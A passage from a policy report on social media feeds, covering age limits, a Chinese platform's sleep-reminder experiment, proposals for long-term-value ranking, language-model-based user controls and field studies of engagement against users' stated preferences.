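Users may respond to a law by moving to a service it does not cover, as many young Australians did with Lemon8. Meta seems to take this risk seriously. Its settlement with US states includes a default two-hour daily limit for under-18s, among other measures. Meta says it could pay roughly $18 billion under the settlement, but part of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments. IBTimes UK reports that neither joined.

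The law could cover services by what they do instead of by name. New York's rules apply where users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds, so a new app could become covered as it grew. The rules also exempt some small services, but lawyers disagree about which ones. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* (2026) describes an exemption for any platform with fewer than 5 million monthly users or fewer than 20,000 monthly users who are minors, unless minors are its main audience. Mondaq instead treats a platform that reaches either number as covered. An app with 4 million monthly users, half a million of them minors, would be exempt on Hunton's reading but not on Mondaq's.

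A law can still help users even if it moves them to other apps. A girl who swaps two hours on Instagram for half an hour on a smaller app may well be better off, though she may be worse off if the smaller app does less to remove dangerous content. The outcome depends on where users go and how long they spend there, so a fall in Instagram use alone cannot show that a law has worked.

### Australia's age limit

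Australia's age limit has been in force for about a year. Clements, citing a 2026 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, writes that only one in twenty under-16s complies voluntarily. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the government was toughening the law and doubling the potential penalties for companies.

Compliance of 5% is a poor result for a law meant to free children from a collective trap. In the American experiments, the average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok on their own and $40 to leave if the others did too. If the amount falls in proportion to the share of students who leave, it would drop by about $1, to $58, when 5% left. Australian children may differ from American students, but on these figures a law that few people obey would leave the pressure to join almost unchanged.

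But the figure covers only voluntary compliance, so it excludes children who would have stayed but lost their accounts. It also leaves out any change in the time children spend online, and those who keep secret accounts may use them less. To find out whether the law has improved children's sleep or mental health, researchers would need a comparison group, such as teenagers just above the age limit or children of the same age in another country.

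Supporters can also reply that partial compliance may still change norms. A ten-year-old may have no account to give up, and parents who refuse to allow one can now point to the law. If fewer children in each new year group join, the trap could weaken over several years even though today's 15-year-olds ignore the rule. Compliance may also cluster, and if most of one class stays off Instagram, those children miss little even if most children elsewhere use it.

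Clements, writing in Internet Policy Review, agrees that a ban can suspend a habit while education and further laws establish a new norm, but calls it "an exhaustible resource". Once children know how to get round a ban, it becomes hard to persuade anyone that it works. Norms can also turn against a law. A girl who sees nineteen of her twenty classmates ignoring the age limit learns that hardly anyone takes it seriously. The effect on norms therefore depends on how many children comply over the next few years, especially among those who were too young to have accounts when the law began.

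### Leaving the algorithm unchanged

Supporters of age limits can fairly say that the limits were never meant to change the algorithm, and that a 14-year-old without an account is safe from it on that service however it works. Governments can also combine age limits with rules that change the algorithm, as the EU's proposed KIDS Act would. The objection that the algorithm stays the same is more serious for measures that keep people on an engagement feed and try to make them use it less. In one large experiment, such a measure led people to use the feed more.

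*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on it and receives around 400 videos. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips of less than 30 seconds warmly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

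From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When a user in this group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the scores of the sleep reminders, making them more likely to reach the feed. The bonus ended for that user as soon as one reminder appeared. Everyone else had the ordinary ranking. The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group who had been active on the first day.

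The first column below compares the full treatment and control groups. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the second column estimates the effect on people who received one because of the bonus.

| Outcome during the campaign | Whole treatment group | People who received a reminder because of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +14.75% | +92.85% |
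| Overall use | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Time watching live streams | No detectable change | No detectable change |

For someone who uses the app for 1.8 hours a day, a 2.18% increase is a little over two minutes. The effect on late-night use was much larger, and eight weeks after the campaign the treatment group still used the app 3.6% more at night than the control group. The treatment group's overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, the two groups used it equally, as expected if the reminders caused the difference.

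Luo and colleagues think the recommender system learned from people's reactions to the reminders. Suppose a man enjoys celebrity videos but the system underestimates this, so it seldom shows him any and he has few chances to correct the estimate. The bonus puts a famous singer in his feed, he watches to the end, and the system begins to offer him more entertainment. The researchers call this "forced exploration". It reverses the narrowing loop in which a person who is shown only cookery videos has no chance to reveal an interest in history.

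Several results fit this explanation. Effects continued after the bonus ended. Games, anime and sport gained a larger share of recommended videos, while books, current affairs and cars lost some. Subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain most. There was no effect on live streams, which a different part of the app recommends.

The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers did not observe the system updating its estimates. Celebrity videos gained less than games did, which is odd if the system had mainly detected an interest in celebrities. People may also watch different things at 2 a.m., so staying up later could have changed the mix of videos, rather than the mix keeping people up later. The researchers expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences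 between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. They also cannot fully rule out that the celebrities made people like the whole platform more.

Even so, the experiment is a strong warning about nudges, which try to influence a choice without restricting it. When a reminder appears as a video in an engagement feed, people's reactions to it become training data, which a system trained to increase engagement can use to keep them watching. A company that measured only how many people watched the reminders would have called the campaign a success. A company might avoid the problem by keeping these reactions out of the training data or by showing the reminders on a separate screen, though the experiment tested neither.

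The experiment did not test mandatory limits, so it does not show that they fail. People who saw the reminder to stop could still swipe to the next video. A limit that stopped playback at 1 a.m. would prevent this, and the system could not respond by finding a better video. People might evade such a limit or watch more earlier in the evening, but measuring that would require a different experiment. The result is more relevant to the European Commission's demand that TikTok introduce "effective" screen-time breaks, because the system could learn what keeps people awake from a break that takes the form of another short video.

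The researchers also did not measure whether people were worse off. If the system found videos that suited people better, some of the extra viewing may have been worth having, even at night. But better recommendations made the problem worse for people who had meant to go to sleep. The feed was still optimising for engagement, which does not distinguish between viewing people value and viewing they had meant to avoid.

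## The case for changing the algorithm's goal or giving users control

The sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform apparently backfired because the system delivering them was still optimised for engagement. Some reformers would keep the personalised feed but change its goal, or let users choose the goal. In *Better Feeds*, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University published in March 2025, Moehring and colleagues argue that today's engagement feeds and feeds without personalisation are not the only options.

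A feed could use personal information to serve the user, for example by studying a boy's viewing history to find chess lessons he will be glad to have watched. Banning the use of that history would not stop the feed from pursuing engagement, because it could still rank videos by how many clicks they get from everyone. Moehring and colleagues therefore think that laws against personalisation address the wrong problem, and they cite research in which personalisation made users more satisfied and good content easier to find.

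They also see drawbacks in chronological feeds, which favour accounts that post constantly and, in some studies, showed people more abuse and more political and untrustworthy posts. People tend to switch back to an engagement feed if they can, and the company can then claim that its users prefer it.

### A better default

*Better Feeds* proposes that platforms aim for long-term user value instead of engagement. Moehring and colleagues say the best evidence of what users value in the long term is what they ask for through settings and controls. If users haven't set anything, a platform could look at which accounts they chose to follow, or survey some users and predict how the rest would answer. Facebook already asks some people whether a post is "good for the world".

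A ranking formula can include a predicted survey answer just as it includes a predicted like. In the earlier invented example, the provocative election remark scored 0.83 and the garden photograph 0.20. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the photograph worth their time and a 10% chance for the remark, and the platform gives this answer a weight of 2. The photograph now ranks first, with 1.40 to the remark's 1.03, even though the weights for likes and replies have not changed.

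Platforms would have to offer a choice of recommender systems, including at least one designed for long-term value. They would also have to let users say which kinds of item they want to see or block, and then honour those preferences. This may need a rule because Moehring and colleagues cite research in which existing controls often had little or no effect on what people saw.

Minors would get the long-term-value system by default. A company that did not know enough about what minors value would have to give them a feed without personalisation. Personalisation is worth a lot to companies, so this requirement would give them a reason to find out what minors value.

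*Fixing the Feeds* (Cooper and Arnao, 2025) proposes making the better system only an option for American adults. It recommends making that system the default for everyone in its separate proposals for other countries, because the First Amendment may prevent the US government from requiring this. The paper acknowledges that even the milder American version might fail in court.

Companies would also have to publish what information their systems use, roughly how much weight each part of the formula carries, and how they judge the teams that build the feed. If a company judges those teams only by how long people watch, outsiders could see that its stated concern for long-term value has little influence on its engineers.

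### Testing a year of changes

Platforms run thousands of experiments a year, many lasting only days or weeks. A change that makes people more satisfied after six months may reduce use at first, so a company that stops the experiment after two weeks will probably reject it.

Moehring and colleagues propose requiring every platform to keep a "holdout" group, whose version of the service stays frozen for at least 12 months while everyone else receives the company's changes. The company would compare the two groups on how many people still use the service, what they say about it, and measures of harm or benefit such as well-being. It would publish the results, and an independent auditor would check them. The frozen group would still get changes meant only to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as a change that reduces posts encouraging eating disorders.

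If use rose by 8% over the year among people who received the changes, but only 70% of them were satisfied compared with 75% of the holdout group, the public would learn that the company had increased engagement while making its users less satisfied. The auditor matters because a company could make the new version look better by neglecting the frozen one. For example, if engineers stopped retraining the frozen version's models, its recommendations would get worse.

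A holdout group cannot reveal a fault that both versions share, such as autoplay that was already on when the year began. The number of people who stay is also an ambiguous measure, since many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed used TikTok while wishing nobody did. Satisfaction can mislead too, as Bob's case showed.

But the holdout group can help with Bob's problem, because researchers could ask both groups about their tastes and opinions and see whether a year of changes had made the groups differ.

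### Ranking by chosen values

*Better Feeds* leaves the design of the alternative feed to each company. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built one in which users choose the values their feed should promote. They took 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including caring, tradition, novelty, wealth and power. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets a slider for each value, from -1 (less of this) to 1 (more of this). The software multiplies each rating by the slider setting for that value and adds up the results.

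The example below uses invented ratings to show how the garden photograph and the election remark might score for someone who sets caring to 1, connection to nature to 0.5 and power to -0.5.

| | Caring | Nature | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 2 | 5 | 0 | (2 × 1) + (5 × 0.5) = 4.5 |
| Election remark | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 × -0.5 = -2 |

The score doesn't depend on how likely the user is to reply. But the system only reorders posts that X has already chosen for the user's feed, so every post has passed an engagement filter.

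GPT-4o's ratings seem good enough for the purpose. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a typical person's ratings differed from the other raters' average by 1.07 points.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether users could see the difference. They showed 141 people two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that the person held strongly, according to a questionnaire. Participants identified which feed contained more of that value 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and tried to pick out the resulting feed. Those who moved one slider succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one.

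The drop is a problem for anyone with more than one value, because a slider gives people little control if they can hardly tell that they have moved it. The experiments tested whether people recognised the new feeds, which is different from whether they preferred them or would still use them a month later.

The 47 people who could move all 19 sliders produced feeds whose order was almost unrelated to X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that engagement ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. This is weak evidence on its own, because a random shuffle would also produce an unrelated order. The content of the feeds is more informative, since X's ranking most heavily featured pleasure and novelty, while the participants' choices gave the largest boost to posts about the welfare of others.

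### Requests in ordinary language

Sliders offer only the values on the list. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type what they want instead, such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". The system adds a term to the usual formula:

new score = engagement score + (weight × predicted fit with the request)

Having a language model read billions of posts for every typed request would be impractical for a platform. Carroll and colleagues therefore had a language model judge 220,000 examples in advance and trained a much faster model to imitate its judgements. The faster model matches requests to items by comparing lists of numbers, much as X matches users to posts. It can compute the items' numbers in advance, which makes it quick enough for the request to influence the first shortlist as well as the final order. A request could bring up history documentaries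 for someone who has never clicked on one, which reordering an existing feed cannot do.

Carroll and colleagues tested the system with 19 users of the film-rating site Letterboxd. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using the same filters plus typed requests. On seven-point scales, requests raised people's sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. Participants marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

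Someone who opens TikTok while waiting in a queue may have no request in mind, unlike people choosing a film, who have usually sat down to make a choice. The study also gave the request a weight of 0.995, apparently out of 1, so it offers little evidence on how to balance requests against engagement in an ordinary feed.

### Feeds built from interviews

Even people who want a different feed may struggle to describe it. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the "articulation gap" in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). One of their participants asked for sports news and got a feed mostly about soccer. When a language model asked which sports, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

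All 400 participants first wrote a description of a feed they would like. Half of them then answered the language model's questions about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what tone or qualities the posts should have. The others wrote a second description with the help of written tips. The system built a feed from each description, using posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds side by side.

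| How participants made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written tips | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped modestly, but the tips did not help. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and 50% in the feeds built from their first descriptions. Some found the interview feeds repetitive. A *Star Wars* fan got less *Star Wars*, probably because the system had few posts on the subject and the fan's other preferences lowered their ranking. The 48% comes from a comparison with a feed built from the user's own unaided description, so it does not show that people would prefer an interview feed to the one X or TikTok gives them.

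The interview also made people harder to please. Interviewed participants rated even their first feed lower than the other participants rated theirs. They may have discovered what they really wanted, in which case an interview gets closer to a reflective preference than a click does. Or the interviewer, which offered examples with its questions, may have given them new standards. A platform that used such interviews would also be unsure whether it was learning its users' preferences or shaping them.

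### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

These studies lasted minutes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They tested three ranking algorithms chosen through a competition among researchers and two of their own.

Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the top posts to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts and sent the result back. For the control group, the server returned the posts unchanged after the same half-second delay, so slower loading could not explain any difference between groups. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and were included in the results, 2,729 of them in the control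 group.

Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. The researchers measured it by asking people to rate each party's supporters from 0 to 100 and say how comfortable they would be having friends from each side.

| Algorithm | Users | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear effect |
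| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | -0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | No clear effect |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | No clear effect |
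| Add News | 1,444 | Added news on the user's interests from 95 credible and politically varied sources | -0.044 |

Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by a small amount, 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone in the middle past about 1% of the population. The gap between people's ratings of the two sides shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change reversed about two and a half years of growth. People felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own.

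The result could be a fluke. The study had ten main outcomes, and even if the algorithms had no effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result this unlikely. But the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, and an earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, covered later in this report, found a fall of 2.1 points.

The effects on use were also small. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X, although Diverse Approval reduced use there. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, nobody knows why X was different.

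People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes were mainly responsible. Both showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow, and political news can be unpleasant to read even when it makes readers less hostile. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People did not know more about the news either, even with Add News, which was designed to inform them. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

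Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Dropout rates were similar in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the participants were not typical users, since they did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. Google's Jigsaw unit, which made the classifiers behind the two bridging algorithms, helped pay to test those algorithms.

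Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarised users might share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists might change what they write if anger no longer drew an audience. These effects are plausible but untested, and creators could learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate without being any fairer to their opponents.

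The experiment shows that changing an algorithm's goal can affect users' attitudes without driving them away. But the researchers chose the goal of reducing polarisation without asking users whether they shared it. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, but it also worsened users' reported experiences the most. Adding compassion and removing outrage reduced polarisation by nearly as much without clearly worsening those experiences. Anyone proposing a better goal for a feed therefore has to say whether it is meant to serve the user or society, since the two can conflict.

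### Ranking by somebody else

The extension was a small example of third-party ranking, in which one company runs the social network and someone else decides the order of the posts. Bluesky openly allows outsiders to build feeds with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze, and any user can subscribe to them. Popowski and colleagues report tens of thousands of these feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, free software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps use feeds like the ones in the experiment, or create their own. AI agents that filter posts for one person, covered in a later section, would take the idea further.

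Third-party ranking would partly solve the collective trap, because students could replace TikTok's algorithm without leaving the app their classmates use. It would also let feeds compete on quality without each having to attract its own network of users first.

Most large platforms do not let outsiders replace their ranking in this way, and they have little reason to start, because their ranking holds the attention they sell. The browser extension bypassed this restriction only on desktop computers. Somebody also has to pay for the computing, and a third party funded by advertising would have the same reason as Meta to maximise engagement.

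### Will people use the controls?

Very few people change their settings. Moehring and colleagues concede this, and note that few people use the feeds without profiling required by the EU's Digital Services Act, which are hard to find. An option designed for long-term value could also go little used, so the difference between the American and global versions of *Better Feeds* matters. In the United States most adults would stay on the engagement feed, while elsewhere they would be moved off it automatically.

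Many controls are hard to find or do little, so low use does not prove that people are content. Platforms could ask people what they want when they sign up or after a major update. Moehring and colleagues cite studies by platforms in which people made more use of controls that were easier to find. Even if only a minority answer, a model can help everyone else by using those answers to predict what similar people would say. These predictions could be wrong, though, because people who fill in settings may want different things from people who don't.

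Someone who ignores the settings can still try to train the feed by skipping what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses game theory to work out when this is worth the effort. In the model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to start on an item, but an impulsive part decides how long to continue. The algorithm is designed to prolong sessions and infers the type of user from the items they accept.

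One of Shirali's examples is a man who wants calm music while he works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract him. Once he starts on the singer's songs he listens for a long time, so the platform keeps offering them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to him and each of the singer's is worth 8. Refusing the singer costs him 8 now and gains him 2 on every later recommendation. If the platform's other listeners mostly want the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if he looks far enough ahead:

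minimum number of recommendations = value of what he wants ÷ (value of what he wants − value of what tempts him)

Here that is 10 ÷ (10 − 8), so he has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer's songs were worth 9 to him, he would have to look more than ten ahead. He has to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is almost as good as the one he wants, though he then also loses less by giving in. A listener who doesn't look far enough ahead ends up training himself to suit the algorithm.

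A button that lets him signal his disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because he can press it and still listen to a few of the singer's songs instead of refusing them all. If that nuisance counts as 1 and the singer's songs keep him listening twice as long as calm music does, the minimum falls from 5 to 3.5.

The model assumes that the algorithm correctly interprets users' signals and that users know what is good for them, and Shirali did not test it on people. The model still gives a reason for the rule that platforms must honour stated preferences. A "not interested" button reduces the burden only if the system acts on it. Otherwise, users have to go back to refusing things they half want.

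### Will companies lose money?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that platforms may lose little engagement by changing their rankings. On Facebook, the new rankings reduced use by 22 seconds a day, about 1% for someone who spends half an hour there, and on X they increased use. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could serve society better without hurting their business. Moehring and colleagues also cite studies in which pursuing other goals reduced engagement by a low to moderate amount.

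But the Challenge measured time on computers, not advertising revenue. It is also hard to see why so few companies have adopted better feeds if they cost nothing. Moehring and colleagues blame incentives, since investors reward quarterly growth and managers reward teams for producing it. Even a 1% loss could matter to a company if its rivals did not share it, so the earlier case for binding every platform applies here too.

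### Who defines long-term value?

A law requiring platforms to serve long-term value would need someone to define it. *Better Feeds*, by Moehring and colleagues, leaves most of that decision to companies, partly so that each can choose a definition that suits its service and partly to avoid First Amendment problems. This keeps officials from deciding which posts are good for people, but it also leaves room for evasion. One of the measures a company could report is how often people use the service over time, so TikTok could relabel its existing retention target as long-term value.

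Moehring and colleagues propose two ways to check a company's account of what its users want. The company would need to support it with evidence of what users say they want, since usage data alone would not be enough. Governments could also run their own surveys across platforms, as regulators in Britain and Australia already do, to see whether users agree with the company's account.

Even when people agree on what an algorithm should promote, the measure they choose can reward something else. Stray and colleagues planned to use a classifier to promote nuanced posts, but dropped it when they found that it mostly rewarded long comments. They also dropped a penalty for profanity because it caught too many constructive posts. A company that ranked billions of posts by such measures would teach its users to write at length and avoid swearing, and might report that its feed had become more thoughtful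 even if it had not.

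## Whether feeds give people what they want

People who propose changing a feed's goal assume engagement is a poor guide to what users want. Defenders of engagement ranking reply that people watch what they like and stop when they have had enough, so a feed that keeps them watching longer is probably serving them better. Critics think people often keep watching on impulse. Long sessions are consistent with both views, so researchers have had to look for evidence other than time spent.

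### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces its mathematical model of a feed with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely refill it.

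In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After that, whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self can leave only after an item that lacks this appeal. Kleinberg and colleagues call the probability that an item has this appeal its "moreishness". They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, which is an assumption of the model.

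Let p be the moreishness of the items and q the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Let v be the value of a wanted item and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the items the user wants, and the part with p covers those they watch after they have had enough.

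Suppose each video a woman wants to watch is worth 3 to her, the time any video takes is worth 1, and after each video there is a 50% chance that she has seen enough. On average, she wants two videos, which leave her better off by 4. Each video she watches after she has seen enough leaves her worse off by 1.

| Moreishness | Average videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
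| 75% | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 | 0 |
| Above 80% | 0 | 0 |

If a company made its videos steadily more moreish, the user's sessions would triple in length. But once moreishness passed 80%, her reflective self would expect a visit to do more harm than good, and she would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

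Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the videos had no moreishness but held her real interest better, so that she still wanted more 80% of the time, she would again watch five on average, but they would be worth 10 to her instead of 1. A company that looked only at session length could not tell the two cases apart.

The company in this model wants its users to be happy, and it fails only because it assumes that their behavior shows what they want. A subscription service without advertisements that judged its videos by watch time could therefore make the same mistake, and an outside ranker with only click data could too.

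Some moreishness may be welcome, since gripping videos are often better. If the value of each video in the example rose from 3 towards 4 as moreishness rose from 0% towards 100%, the woman would be best off at about 29%. Maximising engagement would push moreishness to about 85%, where she gains nothing. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

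Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide to what people want when no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. Finding out whether real feeds come close to meeting these conditions requires experiments.

### Twitter users rate their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of 806 people's Twitter feeds in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The newest tweets served as a baseline, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

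Participants then judged the tweets from both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they described the emotions the author expressed and those they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to their opponents and how it made them feel about each side.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
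|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | -0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | -0.18 |

If scores followed a bell curve, a typical tweet from the engagement feed would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets, but people would prefer it to only about 52% of them. Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. The algorithm was therefore much better at keeping people on the platform than at choosing tweets they said they wanted. When it chose political tweets, people wanted them less than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

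These results support complaints about political posts better than complaints about the whole feed. Since people rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall, it must have picked better non-political tweets or a better mix of subjects. Readers felt a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and each judged a feed from a single moment.

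Milli and colleagues also tested the obvious remedy by building a new feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly twenty that person had judged. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Republican would have seen fewer Democrats attacking Republicans but about as many Republicans attacking Democrats. People's feelings about the two sides were no better than with the engagement feed.

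Serving stated preferences could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. How much more one-sided is uncertain, because the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets, and few of those may have been civil posts from the other side. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided.

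### Users' values and their replies

People can want to see a post that conflicts with their values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) therefore compared feeds with users' values rather than with their wishes about single posts. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X about the 19 values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues turned into sliders. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and identified which of them the algorithm had promoted to the main feed. A language model rated the values each post expressed.

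The researchers then ranked the 19 values by their importance to the user and compared this order with rankings of how strongly the posts expressed each value or the algorithm promoted it. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders match, -1 that they are reversed, and 0 that they are unrelated.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts the user follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
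| Values the algorithm promotes | -0.23 | -0.04 |
| Posts the user reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replies to | -0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that fitted those values less well (the average correlation for promoted values was -0.15). It favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and held back posts about caring for others and being dependable. Users did not fully notice this. On average, those in both parties believed that the algorithm slightly favoured their values.

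A correlation of -0.15 is weak, and it describes only the effect of ranking on a supply of posts that already suits users fairly well, so the feed as a whole could still match their values more often than not. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats, at -0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04. The evidence of a mismatch is solid only for Democrats.

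Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. Suppose a Democrat sees a post that offends her and argues with it. Her reply leads the system to show her more posts like that one, which gives her more to argue with.

The data fit this loop but do not establish it. The figures on users' own behaviour come from 961 interactions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those interactions were replies, there were only about 65 replies. Posts that were popular across X also tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, so Democrats might have seen posts that didn't match their values even if they had never replied to any. The researchers say the cause still needs to be tested directly.

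Stanford University's summary of the research, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the findings in reporting that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, because the likes and reposts in the study matched people's values fairly well. Replies to opponents can also reflect people's values rather than impulse. Someone who cares about refugees may answer a hostile post about them for that reason, and would stand by the reply. The system is wrong when it infers from the reply that they would like ten more hostile posts.

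Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has confirmed part of this account. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote in August 2026 that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. But he said the algorithm no longer favoured replies as it once had. A month earlier, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by a factor of about ten.

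The weights X published that month still count a reply ten times as much as a like, so the company seems to have changed whose posts benefit from replies more than it changed how much a reply counts. The 2024 figures may no longer describe X. If Bier is right about the effect, a company can remove much of the mismatch by adjusting one signal while still ranking posts by engagement.

### The feed people would choose

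In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. Participants then acted as the algorithm, dividing ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged with the reliable ones more often.

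Twenty of them, aged 19 to 24, went on to an interview. Each picked one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built that person's ideal news feed from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. The participants' feeds leaned left, as the participants themselves did, but contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed.

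The interviews are better evidence of what young people think a good feed looks like than of what they would enjoy. Participants were choosing for somebody else, and Kim and colleagues designed the task to draw out the kind of judgement a conscientious editor might make. The researchers also excluded four people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they did, because they meant to study how people explain that gap, not how common it is.

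Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. Anyone who engaged with an unreliable post and then gave that kind of post one coin or none counted as having a gap. But ten coins split equally among eight posts is only 1.25 each, so a single coin could mean mild interest rather than rejection.

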